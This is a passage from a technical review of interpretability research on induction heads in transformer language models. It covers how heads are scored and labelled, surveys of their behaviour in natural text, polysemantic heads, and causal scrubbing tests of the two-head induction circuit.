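Rare and frequent tokens might also engage different parts of a model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in five open Pythia models. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and ran an automated search for the connections each model needed to copy tokens from each band. The search returned different circuits for different bands, with larger ones for rare tokens. But connections found with one band also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered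 at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits. Changing the token pool may therefore change which components a method picks without changing how the model copies. The study examined circuits, not prefix-matching scores, so it is only indirect evidence about the scores.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3 on 128 tokens repeated once. They trained small models in two stages to find out what the second inherits from the first. After a first stage on only bracket sequences, the model had no induction heads. A rule that takes the highest-scoring heads could not have given this result, because it always returns some heads, even if none of them does induction.

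Fedorchenko and Alumäe use rules of the second kind. They study speech recognisers in which an unchanged language model reads converted audio, and they stop the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to the audio. Ten heads are about 5% of all heads in Gemma 2-2B but only 1.5% in Llama 3.2-3B and 1.2% in Ministral 3-3B. The share of wrong words rose from about 4% to between 23% and 54% in Gemma, to 7–8% in Llama and to 4–6% in Ministral. Gemma may rely more on its induction heads, or its error rate may have risen more because a larger share of its heads was blocked. In another experiment they select the top 3% of heads, which is six in Gemma, 20 in Llama and 25 in Ministral.

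Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, let the scores set the limit. They sort the heads from highest to lowest score and look for the elbow, the point where the curve bends most sharply away from a straight line between its ends. The number of heads they keep is

$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\; K_{0.3}\big)$$

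where K₀.₁ and K₀.₃ are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3. If the elbow comes at the 30th head, 24 heads exceed 0.1 and 12 exceed 0.3, the rule keeps 24.

In GPT-2 small, this rule finds 24 to 26 induction heads, depending on the fine-tuning task. That is about a sixth of the model's 144 heads, whereas a top-3% rule would keep four. In Llama-2-7B, the count ranges from 15 after fine-tuning on one question-answering dataset to 61 after fine-tuning on another. Fine-tuning may have changed that many heads, or it may have changed the score curve only slightly, since a small change can move the elbow a long way where scores decline smoothly. The counts alone are not enough to tell which happened.

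Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a ratio instead, on a different input. A pair of tokens, A and B, appears once in a 256-token sequence, and A appears again later. Xu counts a head as an induction head if its attention to B is at least 50 times a baseline for the other positions. The printed formula sets the baseline at 1/255, which would limit the ratio to 255, but Xu reports ratios above 27,000 for other kinds of head, so the baseline was probably the average attention that the other positions actually received. With either baseline, a ratio of 50 corresponds to an attention weight between about 0.16 and 0.20, a looser threshold than 0.3.

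Xu also checked how much the limit matters. In Pythia 1B, a limit of 50 keeps three heads and a limit of 30 keeps six, but ablating just the three has 94% of the full effect on accuracy, so the heads near the limit contribute little in this case. However, the 94% refers to a drop of four percentage points, because the intact model gets only about 4% of these predictions right. Its accuracy may be this low because one repeated pair is weak evidence that a text repeats itself.

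| Work | Input | Which heads count | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, four copies | No fixed limit | Measured |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50 tokens, two copies; fewer if the model's context is short | No label; they follow the highest score during training | Measured, but the main results use attention |
| Li, Sen and colleagues | 50 tokens, two copies | Elbow, with limits at 0.1 and 0.3 | Not measured |
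| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | 50 tokens, two copies | Top 10 heads, or top 3% | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 20 tokens, two copies | Mainly the strongest head in each model | Measured in separate checks |
| Fittschen and colleagues | 128 tokens, two copies | Score above 0.3 | Not part of the label |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 tokens, two copies | No limit; they ablate from the top of the ranking | Not measured |
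| Xu | 256 tokens with one repeated pair | Attention at least 50 times the baseline | Not part of the label |

### Labels that rest on attention alone

Most of the recent papers label heads as induction heads without checking that they copy, although copying is half of the original definition. This is partly justified. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially at the top of the range. Aoyama and colleagues report only prefix matching in their main results because they found the two measures to be highly correlated.

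As a causal check, Chen and colleagues zeroed the strongest induction head in Pythia-14M. They gave the model sequences in which three random tokens appeared once and the first two appeared again later, and measured how far zeroing the head lowered the third token's logit. This effect and the head's prefix-matching score rose together during training. They tested only one head, chosen because it scored highest, so the result provides little evidence about heads scoring near a cut-off.

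Attention can be misleading when a head attends to the right token but lowers its logit. Fedorchenko and Alumäe mention earlier work on copy-suppression heads, which suppress tokens that the model would otherwise copy. If such a head attends to the earlier successor, an attention-only test labels it an induction head, even though it has the opposite effect.

A head's prefix-matching score can also rise while the model gets worse at copying. When Fittschen and colleagues replaced the output of a small model's first MLP layer with its average over text, the prefix-matching score of induction head 5.8 rose from 0.70 to 0.80, but the model's loss on copying also rose, from 6.2 to 7.8. The replacement affected the whole model, so this result does not show that head 5.8 itself copied less.

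The choice of measure also affected a study that traced induction heads to their training data. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each training example contributed to a head's development, then repeated the most influential examples during training to see whether the head formed sooner. Their main method scored a head by how much it raised the logit of the correct next token. When they used the prefix-matching score instead, the examples they selected did less to promote the head. They concluded that the OV circuit matters for finding such examples. This comparison concerns the selection of training data, so it does not show that attention-only tests mislabel heads.

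A head can also get the wrong label when the signal used to identify it is too general, as Xu's results illustrate. Before measuring attention to specific positions, Xu ranks heads by the number of independent directions that a head's output takes across many inputs, added up over training. In a 124-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 type, three of the top six heads were induction heads, but attention patterns showed that the other three were previous-token heads. Prefix matching, which is more specific, told the two kinds apart.

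Xu then removed all six heads together, which cut accuracy on the induction task from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 10.6%. This result alone would not have exposed the mistake, because it is consistent with all six being induction heads. The difference appeared when Xu removed the heads one at a time. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points for each real induction head and by at most 1 point for each of the others.

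### What the input cannot reveal

Among 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that any token appears twice is about 2.4%. Nearly every token in the second copy therefore appeared exactly once in the first, followed by a single possible next token, and the tokens before the two occurrences match as well. Heads that work in different ways can get the same score on such an input.

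A head could even get a perfect score without using the tokens at all. The right position is always N−1 places back, so a head that always attended 49 places back would score 1 at N = 50. A trained model is unlikely to contain such a head, and varying the sequence length, as Chen and colleagues do, rules it out. A head that matches only the current token is harder to distinguish from one that needs three tokens in a row to match, because their scores would differ only at the first two tokens of the second copy, where the longer match is not yet available.

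The input also gives a head only one successor to attend to, whereas ordinary text often offers several. A story may contain "the cat sat", then "the cat ran", then "the cat slept". In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied how heads choose between successors, using a group of heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba. They selected these heads because their attention resembled that of head 15.4, a typical induction head. They then gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row.

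Head 15.1 attended mostly to the latest copy and head 15.6 to the first, while head 15.4 divided its attention about equally among all the copies. Head 15.7 also used all the copies, but attended to the tokens around the successor as well. If the heads attended in the same way in the story about the cat, 15.1 would favour "slept", 15.6 would favour "sat", and 15.4 would support all three verbs.

With two copies of a random sequence, there is only one earlier successor to attend to, so the test cannot show whether a head prefers some successors over others. Olsson and colleagues use four copies, which can show this, but the average discards the information. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to earlier successors, its score is the same whether the whole 0.9 goes to the most recent one or is split equally among them.

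Saanum and Schulz also scrambled the third copy of the phrase, so that its word order no longer helped predict what came next. Heads 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to it. A head that matches several tokens in a row would do the same, because most of those matches fail in a scrambled phrase.

In their experiment with three differently scrambled phrases in random order, head 15.7 favoured the matching phrase only after the first three. They suggest that the head learns within the text, perhaps from its prediction errors. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. In their example order, A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C, the first two phrases have no earlier match, so the head could not have shown a preference there even if it had one from the start.

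The evidence consists of attention maps for a few prompts in one model, without scores or ablations. It shows that heads with the typical induction pattern can differ in which successors they attend to, but not how common this is or how much it changes the model's predictions.

Random sequences also lack meaning. A head that treats "car" and "automobile" as a match gets the same score as a head that matches only identical tokens, because the input never contains a near match. The input also contains nothing else that might draw the head away from the repetition, which is the situation Variengien's fallback conjecture describes. To see either effect, researchers have to measure the same attention in natural text, wherever a token recurs.

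## Surveying what the head does in natural text

Measuring a head's attention wherever a token recurs shows how often the head does induction in natural text, but not what it does elsewhere. Claims about the head's main or only function depend on both, so testing them requires a survey, in which researchers sample ordinary text and sort the positions by what the head does at each one.

### Drawing the sample and sorting it

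1. *Sample without selection.* Draw passages at random from text like the model's training data. A sample of passages that all contain repetition would make any head capable of induction look as if it did little else.
2. *Look across the whole range of attention strengths.* The examples with the strongest attention are the easiest to read, but they may all come from one function. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to a matching bracket in 50 passages, and 0.4 to an earlier successor in 5,000. The top 20 examples would all be brackets.
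3. *Sort the cases by a written rule.* A rule for induction might be that more than half of the head's attention, not counting the start token, goes to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. Without a rule, a reader who expects induction will tend to find it in ambiguous cases.
4. *Report the unclassified share.* A list of functions with examples gives no idea whether the list covers 95% of what the head does or 20%.

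Such a survey gives two proportions. Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 positions, the current token has appeared before at 4,000, and at 800 of those the head attends mainly to a token that followed an earlier occurrence. Suppose also that the head attends mainly to something other than the start token at 2,000 positions in all. The head then performs induction at 20% of the positions where it could, and induction makes up 40% of its activity. A claim about the head's main function concerns the 40%, and a fuller description would also have to cover the other 1,200 active positions.

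The size of the sample limits what a survey can rule out. If a head performs a function at one position in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 positions has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A sample of 5 million would contain about 500.

Averages over natural text can hide a rare function even when the sample includes it. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted each GPT-2 small head's output from its average behaviour on the token types present, then measured how far the real output departed from the prediction. On natural web text, the induction heads' departures were in the bottom third of the model's 144 heads. When text of the same kind was repeated back to back, heads 5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 showed the four largest increases. Adler and colleagues conclude that the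 natural-text average understates these heads because the repetition they respond to is rare. A survey therefore needs one count over all sampled positions and another over only those where the function could occur.

Averages can also suggest a function that a head does not have. When Adler and colleagues averaged over all occurrences of each word, head 6.2 of the same model seemed to treat the names of months unusually. But the effect was stronger in two other heads, and in a direct comparison of individual occurrences the difference was only 0.007, indistinguishable from zero.

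*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B on 100 stretches of 2,048 tokens from four novels. It added up attention weights instead of counting positions. About 60% of the weight went to sinks, which are positions, such as the start token, that receive attention when a head has no relevant token to attend to. The survey sorted the rest by rules based mostly on distance and token type.

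| Where the attention went | Share outside the sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back (unclassified) | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, and the tokens before them | 2.5% |
| The token after the last copy of the current token | 1.7% |
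| The same, matching the model's internal state instead of the token | 1.7% |

Literal induction is thus a very small part of what attention does in novels, at least by weight. But the pooled figure is a poor guide to any one head. Head 18.0 gave about half of its attention outside the sinks to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Some of this could be coincidence, because common words recur constantly. Oskin therefore compared the attention these tokens received with the head's average attention at the same distance. When only the current token matched, head 18.0 gave them about 21 times that average, compared with 1.7 times across all heads.

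The low unclassified share, 17.3%, depends on what counts as a classification. "Content words 65 or more tokens back" describes where a head attends without identifying its function. Counting that row as unclassified would raise the share to about 36%, and most of the first row also consists of distances. The number of heads with a single function is just as sensitive to the choice of categories. Under the detailed rules, 1,005 of the 1,024 heads were diffuse, and the typical head's largest category held only 23% of its attention. When Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads had nearly all their attention in the family for nearby text. A survey that counts single-function heads therefore needs to specify how broadly it defines a function.

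### Matches without a repeated token

Some heads that pass the random-token test also do more than literal induction. Two examples come from the 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues studied. They give scores for both heads and for the head they chose as their simplest case.

| Head | Layer, out of 40 | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
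| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 8 in their table, 26 in their text | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal copier has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three heads. The heads were hand-picked, so this does not establish a trend, but it shows that a higher score on random tokens does not necessarily mean a more literal head. All three scores exceed 0.5, the most that a plain average could reach with four copies of the sequence. The published score therefore probably adds up a head's attention to all the earlier successors.

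Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on text that repeats the same content in English, French and German. From a word in one language, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that comes next in meaning. Word order differs between the languages, so the attended position jumps around instead of moving forward one word at a time. The head does not always directly raise the logit of the right translation, though its contributions favour it overall. They guess that later layers process the head's output further, which would also fit its low copying score.

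For the pattern-matching head, they wrote lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and a number identifying the template. At the colon, the head attended mostly to an earlier line of the same type. For "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish", another month and animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word but not the pattern. On a range of similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to the right places, compared with the roughly 25% they would have received if attention had been spread evenly over the earlier labels. The text was artificial and the measurement covered only the colons, so the result shows that the head can match patterns but not how often it does.

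Matching of this kind also occurs in ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's attention over a large dataset, with passages grouped by how strongly the head attends. The paper applies the tool to four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, one of which matches line endings by sound. If one line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely.

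To see what the head was matching, Luger and colleagues used a learned dictionary of features, which are directions in the residual stream that each represent some property of the text. If the vectors at the two positions are approximately sums of features,

$$x_i \approx \sum_m a_m f_m, \qquad x_j \approx \sum_n b_n f_n,$$

then the attention score splits into one term for every pair of features:

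$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, f_n$$

In a head that copies literally, the largest terms would pair "the current token is X" with "this token comes after X". In the rhyming head, a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line pairs with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit works as it does in literal induction, reading a line break and writing "predict a line break", so the head is fuzzy only in where it attends.

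A token-level score misses this even on natural text. Luger and colleagues compute such a score by averaging a head's attention over all pairs of positions that fit the literal pattern in an ordinary dataset. But "gleam" has not appeared before in the poem, so there is no position to score, however strongly the head attends to the line break. The score still counts only literal matches, even though the input is now natural text rather than random tokens. A head that does both kinds of induction is scored only on the literal part, and a head that does only the fuzzy kind may look inactive.

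Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely. Some match words across languages, a word with its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens, are a related case.

A head can also require an exact match on the current token and still choose among that token's earlier copies by meaning. Oskin selected 16 heads in Mistral-7B that read from earlier copies of the current token, and compared the copy they chose with the one whose preceding tokens matched best. The two were the same about half the time. In about a tenth of all cases they differed and the heads' choice led to the model's prediction. In these cases, the chosen copy usually had no preceding token in common with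 the current position. For example, at "to pay the", the heads attended to "to tell the coach", in a scene just before. The heads chose the most recent copy in only 35–40% of these cases, so a rule that checks only the last copy, like the one behind the 1.7% in the table above, would miss most of them. The result does not show how strongly the heads favour meaning over matching tokens. Any copy chosen over the best-matching one will tend to match poorly, and Oskin did not measure how common poorly matching copies are.

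These cases suggest that the GPT-2 small heads Variengien described might be fuzzy induction heads, since they depended heavily on distant context but scored low on random tokens. But a head that tracks a document's topic would show the same combination, and GPT-2 small seems to have one. Adler and colleagues examined the eight passages where head 9.8 departed furthest from its predicted output, and in all eight it favoured words related to the topic, such as the names of basketball teams in a sports report. To tell fuzzy induction from topic tracking, researchers would have to look at where Variengien's heads attend.

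The wider description suggested earlier, in which a head looks for a similar context, would cover the rhyming and translating heads. But it is almost impossible to refute unless it specifies the kind of similarity, because any two passages are similar in some respect. For example, we can test "matches line endings that rhyme" by replacing "dream" with "stone" and checking whether the attention disappears.

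### Unrelated functions in one head

Translation and literal copying at least have a family resemblance. The functions of a polysemantic head have nothing to do with each other.

Chan cited head 1.4 of a small four-layer attention-only model as a possible case, and it is a good example of how a survey can reveal this. Researchers drew 5,000 prompts uniformly from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code. This produced about 5 million rows of attention, each showing how the head divides its attention from one position. They then defined a few simple behaviours and labelled a row only if one behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its attention.

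The most common behaviour was attention to a few preceding tokens. This was followed by inactivity (attention to the tokens that mark the start and end of a text) and by rows that fitted no definition. The definitions explained very little at some kinds of position. For example, when the current token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces of indentation, about 87% of rows fitted none of them.

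A strict rule makes the unclassified share larger, because a row with 90% of its attention on one behaviour does not count. But the researchers also found a missing function among the unclassified rows. From an indented line break, the head often attended to an earlier line break with deeper indentation. The researchers believe this accounts for most of the unexplained rows at indented line breaks, though they did not count them.

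Attention alone does not show that the model uses any of these behaviours, so the researchers wrote prompts for three of them and made the head attend only to the start token, one position at a time. The effects at the position where the behaviour occurred were as follows.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
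| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same change at other positions in the prompts had little effect. For the third behaviour, the model usually still ranked the right token first, but with less than half the probability it had before the change, so the rankings alone would have made the head look fairly unimportant.

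This is strong evidence that induction is not the head's only function. It does not show how much each behaviour matters in ordinary code, because the researchers built the prompts to bring the behaviours out. It also does not show whether the behaviours are separate inside the head, because the researchers made no real progress on how the head produces them. Each head in a four-layer model may also have to perform more functions than a head in a large model.

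Luger and colleagues describe a similar head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had identified it as one of the heads that work out how long the current line is, by counting characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, they found three functions:

- From a line break, the head attends to the previous line break, as the earlier research had found.
- From the later part of a long word, it attends to the beginning. The tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".
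- From the last three digits of a year, it attends to the first digit. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

As a check, they took the pairs of positions where the head writes most and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs all fell into distinct clusters, one for each function. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters only as a source of hypotheses, because a direction in which the vectors vary a lot may have little effect on the attention score. They report that few examples fell outside the three functions, but give no percentage.

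The function for years also had an unexpected limit. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the examples suggested that the head handles them all. But when Luger and colleagues put one year after another into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They have no explanation for the cut-off. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed it, because someone who reads examples where the head attends strongly will see only the years for which it does. To find the failures, a survey has to start from the description, collect every place where the head ought to attend, and count how often it doesn't.

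The most widely cited estimate of how common such heads are comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, who put the share of polysemantic heads in GPT-2 small at 90% or more. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Kissane and colleagues trained one for every attention layer, on the outputs of all the layer's heads joined end to end. Each feature $i$ is then a direction with a separate slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the relative size of a slice shows roughly how much of the feature comes from that head:

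$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features with the highest value of $h$. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130 heads (about 90%) had features that seemed unrelated.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed the result for one head without using the autoencoders. Head 10.2's features suggested that it both copies digits that appeared earlier and completes web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks.

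The 90% figure for the whole model is rough and could be too high or too low. Some of the 14 candidates may also be polysemantic, because ten features are a small sample and a head whose top ten are all related may do something else as well. On the other hand, a head with one abstract function can appear to have several if nobody sees what its features have in common. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 tracked the context of a passage and favoured words that suited it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but doing so across different contexts might be a single function. Another eight heads had only one or two features that did not fit with the rest, and counting these heads as having one function would lower the estimate to 85%.

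The estimate also doesn't measure how often a head performs each function. A head that does induction 99% of the time could still have several unrelated features among its top ten. The estimate is evidence against claims about a head's only function, but a polysemantic head may well have a main one. It doesn't imply that 90% of induction heads are polysemantic, and two well-known induction heads, 6.9 and 7.10, are among the 14 candidates for having a single function.

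At least one paper has since cited the number with a different meaning. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the inspection as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads. However, the annotator reported that most heads seemed to do at least two things, and that many of those things had a clear description.

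### One broad function or several narrow ones

A survey can also show that a head does the same thing in many contexts when a narrow test had shown only one. The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 got its name from multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct answer and copies its label. Luger and colleagues looked at the passages where the head attends most strongly, and none was a multiple-choice question. This is not surprising, since such questions are a small part of ordinary text and a model is unlikely to have a head only for them.

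The methods that worked on the line-width head helped little here, because the attention patterns were hard to read and the principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. Breaking the attention scores into features was more informative. On a multiple-choice question, a feature for being about to answer pairs with a feature for the correct answer. In a program that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, different features fill the same two roles. In each case, the head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it to where the model is about to use it.

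The features in these examples do not overlap, so the head could have many narrow functions that merely look alike. To test this, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that pointed in nearly the same direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones all represented some kind of relevant content, although they were almost at right angles to each other in the residual stream. The key weights map these distinct features to nearly the same direction, as one would expect if the head had a single broad function. When they ran the same test on a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

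Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has only one function, but they are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to check against the rest. "Copies whatever is relevant" fits almost any case unless someone specifies beforehand what makes content relevant. Still, the head shows the risk of treating every new example as a new function. A survey with the categories "multiple choice", "sentiment" and "dialogue" would have counted the head as polysemantic.

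The fourth head has the opposite problem, because a narrow description predicts its behaviour almost perfectly on constructed sentences but not on ordinary text. Its natural examples mostly involved places, people and teams, without an obvious rule. After some trial and error, Luger and colleagues suspected that the head looks for the item that does not belong. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. Picking cities at random would give about 20%.

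The weights show how this works. Luger and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the head's query for each country and its keys for various cities, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The average was −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and about zero for a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights apply, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17. The head reverses this relationship, so a country's name suppresses attention to its own cities. They call this same-set suppression.

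The rule was much less useful in natural text. Some of the head's examples didn't involve places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". The head was therefore responding to a country, but nobody could have seen that from the tokens.

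They then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. Attention to "a" fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with the Zambian capital, Lusaka, as the rule predicts. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below the original 0.87, so being a different country explains only part of the head's attention in the original passage.

Luger and colleagues conclude that same-set suppression is real but is only part of what the head does with places. The 98% applies only to one sentence template, just as a high prefix-matching score applies only to repeated random tokens. All of this evidence also concerns where the head attends, so it doesn't establish what the head writes from those positions.

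### Whether a head is the right unit

A model's functions need not correspond one-to-one with its heads, as the idea of attention superposition suggested. For example, *Beyond Components* (2025) splits GPT-2 small's head 9.6, one of the four high-scoring heads that Variengien mentioned, into separate directions with different roles. One responds to the first token of a sequence, another to how prominent a person or thing is in the passage, and another to differences in meaning.

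In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of mismatch in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They broke the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input, and used these as the units of analysis instead of heads. Head 1.1 looks like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But the pieces responsible for this attention, one on the query side and one on the key side, are spread across several heads in the layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended strongly to them.

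The heads do not seem to be duplicates, since they read largely different information from the tokens they attend to, though the evidence for this is weak. The same query piece also pairs with another key piece that responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pairing again involves most heads in the layer, including 1.1. "Head 1.1 attends to the previous token" is therefore a fair summary of what the head mostly does, but it leaves out the head's other functions and the other heads that share this one.

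He et al. reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The replacements consist of thousands of small units that each write in a single direction. About 25% of the units corresponded to parts of several original heads. One of these units predicts the word "you" by induction and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M, both of which do induction.

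It is less clear how much this shows about the original model. A unit that can write in only one direction cannot copy arbitrary tokens, so the method has to divide copying into many units for particular words. Luger and colleagues make this criticism of several such methods and suggest that copying may be easier to understand as one function. The "you" unit might then be a part of ordinary induction that two heads happen to share, not a separate function. Luger and colleagues also wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a function that is hard to see in any single head but clear when several are viewed together.

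*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports experiments on transformers that learned to predict artificial sequences, where researchers knew in advance what the model should compute. Several independent hidden factors governed each sequence. The model had to track every factor, but it didn't need a separate head for each, because only the sum of the heads' contributions affects the result. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to track one, and some contributed to several. Individual heads could look meaningless even when the group carried out exactly the computation that theory predicted. A head that a survey can't classify may therefore be part of an orderly computation shared among several heads.

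A polysemantic head does not have to share its functions with other heads. Luger and colleagues explain this by comparing heads with MLP neurons. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons' outputs to distinguish them. A head can write in many directions, so later layers can distinguish its functions using its output alone. The line-width head may be of this kind, but they have not established this.

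Luger and colleagues propose a test that would be stronger than any survey of attention patterns. They suggest finding weights for three new heads, one for each of the line-width head's functions, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output. If that worked for an induction head, "this head does induction" could become a precise statement about one part of the head, and researchers could measure how much of the head's output comes from that part.

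## Testing the proposed mechanism by swapping inputs

A survey shows what a head does in ordinary text, but not how it finds the position it attends to. The two-head circuit is a proposed explanation of how it does this. One way to test the explanation is to keep the inputs the circuit relies on and swap out everything else that reaches the head. If the explanation is right, the head should work as well as before. Redwood Research developed a method for such tests, called causal scrubbing, and applied it to induction heads in 2022. The textbook version of the circuit recovered only about a third of what the heads contributed to the model's predictions.

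### How causal scrubbing works

The same text reaches a head by several paths through the residual stream. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$. The input appears four times in the formula for its output, and each appearance can have its own label:

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

As long as all four labels stand for the same text, this is the original network. To test whether the second layer uses the first, a researcher can replace $x_3$ with an unrelated text, leave the other three alone, and check whether the output changes. Ablating the whole first layer would be too crude, because it would also remove $f_0(x_1)$, the layer's direct contribution to the output.

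Causal scrubbing applies this idea to a whole hypothesis.

1. Choose a set of texts and a quantity to explain, usually the model's average loss on them.
2. State which paths matter and, if possible, what information each one carries.
3. Give each path that matters the original text, or another text that agrees with it on that information. If a path carries only whether a number is at least 3, an 8 can replace a 5, but a 1 cannot.
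4. Give every other path an unrelated text.
5. Compare the average loss with that of the intact model.

The swapped-in vectors come from real texts, so this is a form of resampling ablation. *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood's account of the method, gives an example of how zero ablation could mislead. A model trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, may learn to use a backup whenever a certain part outputs zero. Zeroing that part would then do little harm, even though the model normally relies on it. Swapping in the part's output from another text would not trigger the backup, so the harm would show.

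### The textbook circuit on natural text

Redwood's model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Like Anthropic's small models, it kept positions out of the residual stream, which rules out pointer arithmetic.

The researchers chose the heads by looking at their attention patterns on short texts rather than by scoring them on random tokens. In "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", heads 1.5 and 1.6 attended from the last "urs" to the "ley" that followed an earlier "urs". They took head 0.0 to be the previous-token head, although it sometimes attended to the current token or the start token.

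For the test, they used web text and measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. To find these tokens, they compared two simple ways of predicting whether B follows A. The first used only P, the overall frequency with which B follows A. The second also counted the earlier occurrences of A in the same text, m of them followed by B and n by something else, and adjusted the log-odds of B by a constant β for each:

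$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} + \beta\,(m - n)$$

They kept a token A if the second method's average loss was lower by some small margin. The filter depended only on the current token, so the sample still included places where that token had not appeared before, or where induction would have given the wrong answer.

On this sample, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text and the rest of the model on the original, the loss rose to 0.213. In terms of probability, this is like going from 85% to 81% for the right token. The gap of 0.053 is what a hypothesis about the heads has to explain, and the loss recovered is the share of the gap that a hypothesis closes:

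$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

where L is the loss when only the paths in the hypothesis receive the original text.

The textbook description of the circuit includes a separate claim about each of a head's three inputs. The researchers tested these claims one at a time, leaving the other two inputs intact, and then all together.

| Input to the induction heads | What still came from the original text | Loss recovered |
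|---|---|---|
| Queries | The embedding of the current token | 51% |
| Keys | What head 0.0 copies from the previous token | 79% |
| Values | The embedding of the attended token | 90% |
| All three | All of the above | 35% |

The test of the keys was especially strict. Head 0.0 could copy only from the previous token, and its attention weights came from the unrelated text, so they could not depend on the passage.

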